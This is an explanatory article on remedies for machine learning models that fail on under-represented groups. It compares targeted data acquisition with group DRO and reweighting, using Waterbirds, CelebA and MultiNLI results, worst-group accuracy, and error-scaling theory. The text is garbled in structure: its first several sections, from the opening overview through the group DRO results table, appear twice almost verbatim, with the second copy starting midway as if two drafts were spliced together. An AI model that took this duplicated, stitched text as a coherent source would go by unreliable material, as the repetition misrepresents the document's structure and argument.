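# Targeted data acquisition as a remedy for model failures on under-represented groups and shifted data

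## Why models fail on rare groups, and the two remedies

Targeted data acquisition means collecting new training examples, or new labels, for the kinds of input on which a machine learning model performs badly or has had little training. Models that are accurate overall often make many errors on groups that were rare in their training data, such as patients from a small ethnic minority or animals photographed in an unusual place. Developers can respond in two broad ways. They can train differently on the data they have, so that errors on the rare group count for more, or they can collect more data where the model is weak. They can also do both, and an important question is whether new data still help when the training procedure already favours the weak group.

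### Standard training and the background shortcut

Most classifiers start from the same recipe. The developer has a training set of $n$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average of those numbers as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

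Empirical risk minimization, called "standard training" here, gives every example the same weight, so a group that makes up 1% of the examples has 1% of the total weight.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds, which shows the consequence clearly. They cut waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs and pasted each bird onto a background of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the four groups defined by bird type and background differ greatly in size. The table combines the group counts from *ExMap* (2024) with the test accuracies that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured after standard training.

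| Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but wrong on every image in the two small groups. The trained network does better than this rule, but its errors fall in the same two groups. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that the background predicts the label in the training data without being part of the task.

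The model in the table has an average accuracy of 97.3%. Its errors on rare groups barely lower this figure, because the average weights each group by its share of the training set. Weighting the four groups equally would give about 85%. Even if the model got every waterbird on land wrong, the weighted average would fall by less than a point. Sagawa and colleagues' own network, which they trained until it fitted the training set perfectly, also averaged 97.3%, but it scored only 60.0% on its worst group, more than twelve points below the worst-group accuracy of the model in the table.

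The same pattern appears in data less artificial than birds pasted onto forests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. On MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another and can use words like "never" and "nobody" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Average accuracy there was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. Liu and colleagues report average accuracy of 92.6% and worst-group accuracy of 59.4% for a model that flags toxic online comments.

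Larger and more varied pretraining has reduced the problem less than hoped. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained simple classifiers on Waterbirds using features from CLIP and SigLIP 2, two networks pretrained on images paired with text, and got worst-group accuracies of 61.6% and 67.4%. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), standard training with four pretrained networks on two datasets gave worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84%. The features may be adequate. When Zaazou and Thomas refitted only the final layer on group-balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.3% and 92.2%, which fits the suggestion in *HSFM* (2026) that the fault often lies in the decision rule on top of the features.

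### Worst-group accuracy and the gap

Two numbers summarise this kind of failure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_g \; \text{acc}_g(\theta)$$

The gap is the difference in performance between groups, usually the best and the worst. People often wrongly treat the two as interchangeable.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on group A and 70% on group B, a gap of 20 points. One modification changes these figures to 74% and 69%. The gap shrinks to 5 points, but only because accuracy fell much more on group A than on group B. Another modification raises the original figures to 96% and 78%, which helps both groups but only narrows the gap to 18 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the first modification, even though it makes the model worse for both groups.

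Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. They argue that many fairness methods encourage it because those methods score only the difference between groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) report a real example in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tested a method that adds a penalty for group differences to the loss. On photographs of skin lesions, with patients grouped by age, it narrowed the gap in AUC from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but the worst group's AUC fell from 84.7 to 82.6. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a more severe case, in which adjusting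 decision thresholds to equalise error rates lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points.

Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. It is a minimum, so the worst group may differ from one model to the next, and a rise in the minimum does not show how any particular group's accuracy changed. It is also noisy when the rare group has few test examples. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this in Waterbirds by building a test set where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which they could do only because they made the images themselves. Worst-group accuracy is still the safer of the two measures for judging a remedy, because a model cannot score well on it by getting worse at everything.

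### Training differently on the same data

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average in standard training with a maximum. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_g\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_g$ is the average over the training examples in group $g$. The long name comes from an equivalent description, in which the model will face a mixture of the groups in unknown proportions and should perform well even on the least favourable mixture. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which never exceeds the largest of them, so the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, but not the groups of the inputs the model receives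 later.

The algorithm keeps one weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to one. At every step it does the following:

1. It picks a group at random, each with equal probability, and draws an example from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.
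3. It updates the model on that example, with the size of the update proportional to the group's weight.

A high loss therefore makes a group's weight grow faster. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the step size is 0.1. After one visit to each group, the weights are about 0.48 and 0.52. After twenty visits to each, they would be about 0.14 and 0.86 if the losses stayed constant. In practice, the losses change as the model improves on the heavily weighted group, and the weight then grows faster for whichever group has the highest loss.

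When Sagawa and colleagues applied this to large networks with ordinary settings, it mostly failed. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Waterbirds was an exception, rising from 60.0% to 76.9%, although they summarized the results as "no improvements". These networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, and once every loss is close to zero, the average and the maximum are too, so changing the group weights has little effect. The errors appear only on new data, where what the network learned from 56 waterbirds on land does not generalize.

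Group DRO worked once it was combined with strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The researchers either raised the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 or stopped training very early. A network constrained in this way has to make errors on some training examples. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, standard training concentrated those errors in the rare group, where training accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on test images was 21.3% with standard training and 84.6% with group DRO.

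That contrast overstates the advantage of group DRO, because the strong penalty also made standard training much worse. A fairer comparison uses each method's best settings from a common range. The reweighting column is for a simpler method that samples each group equally often during training.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO |
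|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The work became known for these gains of roughly 10 to 40 points, which came with a drop of one to four points in average accuracy. Reweighting achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on the language task. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose settings with a validation set in which the rare groups were far more common than in the training set, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier without it. Part of the success of robust training therefore depends on extra labelled examples from the rare groups.

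The Waterbirds result has held up; *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists group DRO at 90.6% on the worst group. The advantage is less dependable on other datasets. In the benchmark by Tan, Hu and Zhang, group DRO beat a carefully tuned standard model on the worst group in only two of seven image datasets. The benchmark defines groups by an attribute such as gender or age, without the label, and its selection rule favours models with small gaps, so its test differs from the one Sagawa and colleagues ran. I read the result more as a warning about weak baselines than as a refutation.

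## Why models fail on rare groups, and the two remedies

Targeted data acquisition means obtaining new training examples, or new labels, for the kinds of input on which a machine learning model does badly or has seen little. It addresses a common failure in which a model is accurate overall but makes many errors on a group that was rare in its training data, such as patients from a small ethnic minority or animals photographed in an unusual place. Developers can respond in two broad ways. They can train differently on the data they have, so that errors on the rare group count for more, or they can acquire more data where the model is weak. They can also do both, and one important question is whether new data still help when the training procedure already favours the weak group.

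### Standard training and the background shortcut

Most classifiers start from the same recipe. The developer has a training set of $n$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average of those numbers as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

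Standard training, technically called empirical risk minimization, gives every example the same weight, so a group that makes up 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that illustrates the consequence. They sorted photographs of birds into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either water or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Bird type and background define four groups of very unequal size. The table combines the group counts listed in *ExMap* (2024) with the test accuracies that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured after standard training.

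| Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

A rule that labels each image by its background alone, "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on every image in the two small groups. The trained network does better, but its errors fall in the same two groups. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task.

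The model in the table has an average accuracy of 97.3%, which hides its poor accuracy on rare groups because the average weights each group by its share of the training set. Weighting the four groups equally would give about 85%. Even if the model got every waterbird on land wrong, the weighted average would drop by less than a point. Sagawa and colleagues' own network, which they trained until it fitted the training set perfectly, also averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, more than twelve points below that of the model in the table.

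The same pattern appears in data less artificial than birds pasted onto forests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a model can use words like "never" and "nobody" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Average accuracy there was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. For a model that flags toxic online comments, Liu and colleagues report 92.6% average accuracy and 59.4% on the worst group.

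Larger and more varied pretraining has not removed the problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained simple classifiers on Waterbirds using features from CLIP and SigLIP 2, two networks pretrained on images paired with text. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% and 67.4%, respectively. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found that standard training on four pretrained networks and two datasets gave worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84%. The features may be adequate, however. When Zaazou and Thomas refitted only the final layer on group-balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.3% and 92.2%. This fits the suggestion in *HSFM* (2026) that the fault is often in the decision rule on top of the features.

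### Worst-group accuracy and the gap

Two numbers summarise this kind of failure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_g \; \text{acc}_g(\theta)$$

The gap is the difference in performance between groups, usually the best and the worst.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on group A and 70% on group B, a gap of 20 points. One modification lowers these figures to 74% and 69%. The gap shrinks to 5 points, but only because accuracy fell much more on group A than on group B. Another modification raises the original figures to 96% and 78%, which helps both groups but only narrows the gap to 18 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the first modification, even though it makes the model less accurate for both groups.

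Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making groups worse off instead of helping the one that lags. They argue that many fairness methods encourage this because they measure only the difference between groups. It also happens on real data. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested a method that adds a penalty for group differences to the loss. On photographs of skin lesions, with patients grouped by age, it narrowed the gap from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but the worst group's score fell from 84.7 to 82.6. The score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that adjusting decision thresholds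 to equalise error rates lowered both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points.

Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. The worst group may differ from one model to the next, and the measure is noisy when the rare group has few test examples. To reduce this noise, Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They could do this only because they made the images themselves. Worst-group accuracy is still the safer of the two measures for judging a remedy, because a model cannot score well on it by getting worse at everything.

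### Training differently on the same data

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average in standard training with a maximum. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_g\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_g$ is the average over the training examples in group $g$. The long name comes from an equivalent description, in which the model will face a mixture of the groups in unknown proportions and training minimizes its loss on the least favourable mixture. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, but not the groups of the inputs the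 model receives later.

The algorithm keeps one weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to one. At every step it does the following:

1. It picks a group at random, each with equal probability, and draws an example from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.
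3. It updates the model on that example, with the size of the update proportional to the group's weight.

A high loss therefore makes a group's weight grow faster. For example, if two groups start at 0.5 each, with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and a step size of 0.1, their weights are about 0.48 and 0.52 after one visit to each group. If the losses stayed the same for twenty visits each, the weights would reach 0.14 and 0.86. In practice, the losses change as the model improves on the heavily weighted group, and weight then shifts toward whichever group has the highest loss.

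When Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to large networks with ordinary settings, it mostly failed. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both group DRO and average-loss training, and on MultiNLI it was 66.4% with group DRO against 65.7%. They conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, although on Waterbirds it scored 76.9% against 60.0%. These networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, and once every loss is close to zero, so are the average loss and the worst group's loss, and changing the group weights has little effect. The errors appear only on new data, where what the network learned from 56 waterbirds on land does not carry over.

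Group DRO began to work when the researchers added strong regularization, which is any technique that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 or stopped training very early. A network constrained this way has to make some errors on the training set. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the errors fell on the rare group under standard training, where accuracy on the training examples was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. On test images, accuracy for the worst group was 21.3% under standard training and 84.6% under group DRO.

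That contrast overstates group DRO's advantage, because the strong penalty also made standard training much worse. A fairer comparison uses each method's best settings from a common range. "Reweighting" in the table is a simpler method that samples from each group equally often during training.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO |
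|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Accuracy on the worst group rises by roughly 10 to 40 points, while average accuracy falls by one to four points. Reweighting achieves most of this gain on the two image datasets and none of it on the language task. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using a validation set in which the rare groups were far more common than in the training set, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier without it. Part of robust training's success on Waterbirds therefore depends on extra labelled examples from the rare groups.

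The Waterbirds result has held up. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists group DRO at 90.6% on the worst group. The advantage is less dependable on other datasets. In the benchmark by Tan, Hu and Zhang, group DRO beat a carefully tuned standard model on the worst group in only two of seven image datasets. That benchmark differs from the original test because it defines groups by an attribute such as gender or age alone, without the label, and its selection rule favours models with small gaps. Its results are still a reason to distrust comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

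Robust training is also limited to shifting weight among examples the developer already has. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compares group DRO with standard training on Waterbirds, with and without the two small groups in the training set. With those groups included, worst-group accuracy was 82.2% for group DRO and 74.9% for standard training. Without them, it fell to 27.6% for group DRO and 33.4% for standard training.

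The original experiments show a milder form of the same limit. In the strongly regularized group DRO model, accuracy on the smallest group dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images, against 1.0 point for the largest. Adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant, raised accuracy further, from 84.6% to 90.5%. The term puts more training weight on groups where a large drop is expected. This compensates for a small $n_g$, but increasing $n_g$ requires new examples.

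### Three kinds of acquisition, and one impostor

Researchers use "acquisition", "active sampling" and "adaptive sampling" for several different acts, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

In active learning, the developer has a large pool of unlabelled examples but can afford to label only some of them, like a hospital with 100,000 unread scans and money for 1,000 expert readings. The developer uses the current model to choose which examples to label. Uncertainty sampling, for instance, selects the examples on which the model is least confident. The developer doesn't need to identify the weak groups in advance, but the pool has to contain them.

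In sampling from a chosen group, the developer names a group and receives a fresh labelled example from it, as when a clinic recruits more patients over eighty. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) states the problem formally, with a fixed budget of $n$ requests. Each request names a group and returns a new input with its label, and the algorithm chooses the next group after each answer. The aim is to direct more requests to the groups that prove harder. This assumes that the groups are known and that someone can supply examples from them on demand.

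Developers often can't collect more data from the rare group, so they add an existing dataset from elsewhere. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) study this with intensive-care records, training on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then adding 1,000 from another. They argue that merging is the realistic case because a hospital has usually exhausted its own data. The added dataset has its own mix of patients and outcome rates, so merging may enlarge the rare group while making the data as a whole less like the population the model will serve.

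Resampling reuses examples the developer already holds, though its description can resemble that of acquisition. The "adaptive sampling" in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) is resampling, because it fills each training batch with more examples from groups that have high loss. On Waterbirds, this would show the network the same 56 photographs more often. Tan, Shen and Chen point out that duplicating examples adds no new information and encourages the model to overfit them. You can't always tell from the algorithm alone whether a method uses resampling or acquisition. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) updates the model at each step on an example from the group that is currently worst off, which is resampling if the example comes from a finished training set and acquisition if someone collects it.

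### The question in testable form

Extra data of any kind often improve a model, so an improvement after targeted collection is not evidence that the targeting helped. Targeted collection should be compared with collecting the same amount of data at random from the same source. On Waterbirds, 1,000 more images in the original proportions would include about 12 waterbirds on land, whereas a targeted collection could consist entirely of them. Targeted images may also cost more. If a photographer has to search through a hundred ordinary pictures to find each rare one, collecting the same number of images requires a larger budget.

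Robust training may already provide the benefit that targeted data would bring, so the two remedies need to be tested together. This takes four models, one for each combination of standard or robust training with random or targeted data. Comparing them tests whether targeted acquisition beats random acquisition on the worst group at equal budget, and whether it still does when robust training is used.

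## What new data can do that reweighting cannot

Group DRO adjusts each group's weight during training, while simple reweighting fixes the weights beforehand. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) showed that the two methods have nearly the same possible outcomes. Both change how much each group counts without adding information about any group. New examples add information, but they reduce only one part of a group's error, so their value depends on how large that part is.

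### Group DRO as a choice of mixture

Let $C_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Suppose $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the group DRO problem, meaning that no small change to the parameters lowers the largest group loss. If the group losses are differentiable there, Słowik and Bottou's first theorem guarantees that some set of weights $\lambda_g$, none of them negative and all summing to one, satisfies

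$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla C_g(\theta^*) = 0$$

The left side is the gradient of the average loss on a mixture that contains each group in proportion $\lambda_g$. The DRO solution is therefore a stationary point of ordinary training on that mixture, a point where the slope is zero in every direction. Such a mixture must exist because otherwise some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss at once, including the largest, and $\theta^*$ would not be a minimum.

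The theorem in the other direction needs calibration constants, which are numbers $r_g$ that the developer subtracts from the group losses before comparing them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big( C_g(\theta) - r_g \big)$$

If a model $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the average loss on a mixture of the groups, setting each $r_g$ to the model's loss on group $g$ makes every difference in the formula zero. A nearby model could improve on zero only by lowering the loss on every group, which would also lower the average loss on the mixture. So $\theta^*$ is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem, and every way of weighting the groups corresponds to DRO with some set of constants.

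The developer uses the constants to set which differences in performance are acceptable. Equal constants give plain group DRO, which can be a poor choice when one group is harder for reasons that training cannot fix, such as photographs from bad cameras. Training then concentrates on that group, and small improvements there make performance much worse on the other groups. The developer can instead set $r_g$ to the lowest loss the model could reach if it were trained only to do well on group $g$. Training then minimizes the largest gap between any group's loss and the lowest loss possible for that group.

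The two theorems match exactly only when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), because every stationary point is then a global minimum. Neural networks have non-convex losses. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give a counterexample with one parameter $w$ and two groups, whose losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$ plus a tiny quadratic term. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where both are about 0.76. The average of the two has a local maximum at the same point. At $w=1$ the average is about 0.48, since one loss falls to zero while the other rises to 0.96. Training on an equal mixture would therefore move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this seldom happens in very large networks, though they say this needs more evidence.

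In practice, the common distributionally robust optimization (DRO) algorithms reweight the existing data. In one version, each round amounts to adding another copy of the worst-off group's examples to the training set. The weights affect the model only while it still makes errors on the training data, which is why Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularization.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate the benefit and the drawback with a linear classifier that can draw only one decision boundary, though the majority and minority groups need different ones. With standard training, the classifier was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. With group DRO, it was right on 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the majority had made up 90% of the population, average accuracy would have fallen from 93.1%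 to 82.9%.

### The limit set by each group alone

For each group, there is a lowest expected loss that the chosen kind of model can reach:

$$r_g^* = \min_\theta C_g(\theta)$$

No DRO solution can do better than $r_g^*$ on group $g$, because $r_g^*$ is defined as the minimum over a set of models that includes the DRO solution. Changing the weights can bring a group closer to this limit but can't change the limit itself.

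Słowik and Bottou advise developers to identify the groups at risk and estimate the best achievable performance on each separately. If that performance is unacceptable for some group, there is no point in using DRO, and the developer should find out whether the cause is too little data, an unsuitable model or something else. Once the separate results are acceptable, DRO can produce a single model that comes close to all of them. The last step is a trial deployment, in which developers examine the worst errors for signs of a group they missed and start again if they find one.

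The limit assumes that the developer knows the expected loss on the group, which would take unlimited data. When the rare group has few examples, a model trained on that group alone may do worse than one trained on everybody. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) found in preliminary tests that fitting a separate classifier to each group raised the error for both. Słowik and Bottou therefore suggest including the other groups' data when estimating $r_g^*$, with a weight tuned for accuracy on group $g$.

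The same shortage of examples also affects robust training. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, argues that a method that optimizes for fairness is more likely to overfit to groups with little data, so a model can look fair in training and still be biased against them. Cousins's remedy is a large enough sample from each group.

### Noise, bias and variance

A group's error has several sources, and more examples help with only one of them. Chen and colleagues separate the sources by imagining that a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random training set of the same size. The typical prediction for an input is the one that most of these models make. The error on group $g$ is then

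$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

| Part | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the best possible prediction from the recorded features is sometimes wrong | New features |
| Bias | The typical prediction differs from the best possible one | A model that can fit the group better |
| Variance | Individual models differ from the typical prediction because they saw different examples | More examples |

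For classification errors, the terms have weights that can be negative, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a model that differs from it may be right by chance.

Reweighting mostly affects bias. In Słowik and Bottou's example, one straight boundary could not fit both groups, and group DRO moved it toward the minority. A more flexible model might have fitted both. Giving a small group more weight can also raise variance, because the result then depends more on a few examples.

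Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error on both unless the developer obtains more information or accepts extra bias or variance. Without new features, the developer can close the gap completely only by making predictions for one group worse than they need to be.

One study tested the effect of adding data using census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap in these false negatives by 40%, and the study's fitted curves put the gap at about 4 points with unlimited data. For false positives, the curves level off at a gap of about 8 points. That is no smaller than the gap in the model trained on the full data (11.1% for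 men and 3.3% for women), so more records of the same kind would not close it.

Noise is a plausible cause of the remaining differences, but it is hard to measure. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another gave an upper bound of 4% for men, contradicting the first. Chen and colleagues also looked for places where features might be missing. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. They suggest that the recorded features explain men's pay better in these jobs, and that finer job categories might help.

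A small group does not always have the highest error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients. Larger training sets narrowed some differences between ethnic groups. In another task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The analysis suggested that targeted sampling of the less represented gender might remove this gap entirely.

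None of these tests involved collecting new data. The income and hospital experiments varied the size of the whole training set, so they are better evidence for adding more data than for targeting it.

### How error falls as a group grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's loss depends on the make-up of the training set. If the set has $n$ examples in total and $n_g$ from group $g$, then

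$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term falls as the group's own sample grows, while the second falls with every added example from any group. The constant $\delta_g$ is the error floor, which combines the noise with any bias that more data cannot remove.

A linear regression shows why both sample sizes appear. Suppose two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts, as when an extra year of schooling raises pay equally in two regions with different base wages. Examples from either group help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept.

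Suppose a group's error is $0.05 + 3/\sqrt{n_g}$, leaving out the term for the total number of examples. Suppose also that the training set has 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples, and that the developer can collect 1,000 more.

| Training set | Majority error | Minority error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 examples | 8.2% | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 more in population proportion | 8.0% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
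| 1,000 more, all from the minority | 8.2% | 11.7% | 8.5% |

Collecting new examples in proportion to the population lowers the minority's error by about half a point, while collecting only from the minority lowers it by 2.8 points. The targeted collection also gives the lower average error, even though the minority is a tenth of the population, because 900 more majority examples hardly change the majority's error.

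Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the exponents are the same for every group, the training set that minimizes average loss gives each group $g$ a share proportional to $(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population. In the invented example, $p$ is one half and $\sigma_g$ is the same for both groups, so a minority that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training set. Even a developer who cares only about average performance therefore has a reason to over-represent small groups, as long as the groups' curves have similar shapes.

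Suppose the minority's error floor is 12% instead of 5%. Its error starts at 21.5%, and 1,000 more minority examples lower it to 18.7%. With 100,000 minority examples the error would be 12.9%, and with a million it would be 12.3%. More data can't take it below 12%, so further progress would need a better model or new features.

The first thousand extra examples lower the error by 2.8 points with either floor, so an early gain does not show where the curve will level off. Fitting the curve to real results is also unreliable. On ratings of fantasy books, Rolf and colleagues estimated a floor of almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.72, which is larger than the losses of around 0.6. They warn against reading too much into the individual numbers.

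### Changing the mix and changing the weights

Rolf and colleagues compared the two remedies directly on five datasets with two groups each. They varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100%, keeping the total size fixed. The tasks were classifying animals and vehicles by whether they move through the air or on land, diagnosing skin lesions in older and younger patients, predicting book ratings in two genres, predicting which online students earn a certificate, and predicting income. For each mix, they trained models the standard way, with reweighting and, on the two image datasets, with group DRO.

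Average loss changed little over a wide middle range of mixes, while the losses of individual groups often changed a lot. Developers can therefore often lower the loss of a weak group without raising the average much. Extreme mixes raised the average loss on some tasks. On the vehicle and animal images, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was almost absent from the training set. Their advantage over standard training shrank as the mix of groups approached the best one, and reweighting helped less than starting with a good mix. Group DRO reduced group losses more than reweighting did on both image datasets. Reweighting had little effect on the student and income data and increased the loss on the book ratings.

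Upweighting can hurt because it makes the training objective depend on fewer examples. In the invented example, counting both groups equally gives each minority example nine times the weight of a majority example. If losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average loss is as uncertain as one from 3,600 examples split evenly between the groups. Collecting 5,000 examples from each group would also give the groups equal influence, but would make full use of all 10,000. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, the best weights depend only on how much the loss varies within each group. Any other weights give a noisier estimate than a suitable change in the mix of groups would.

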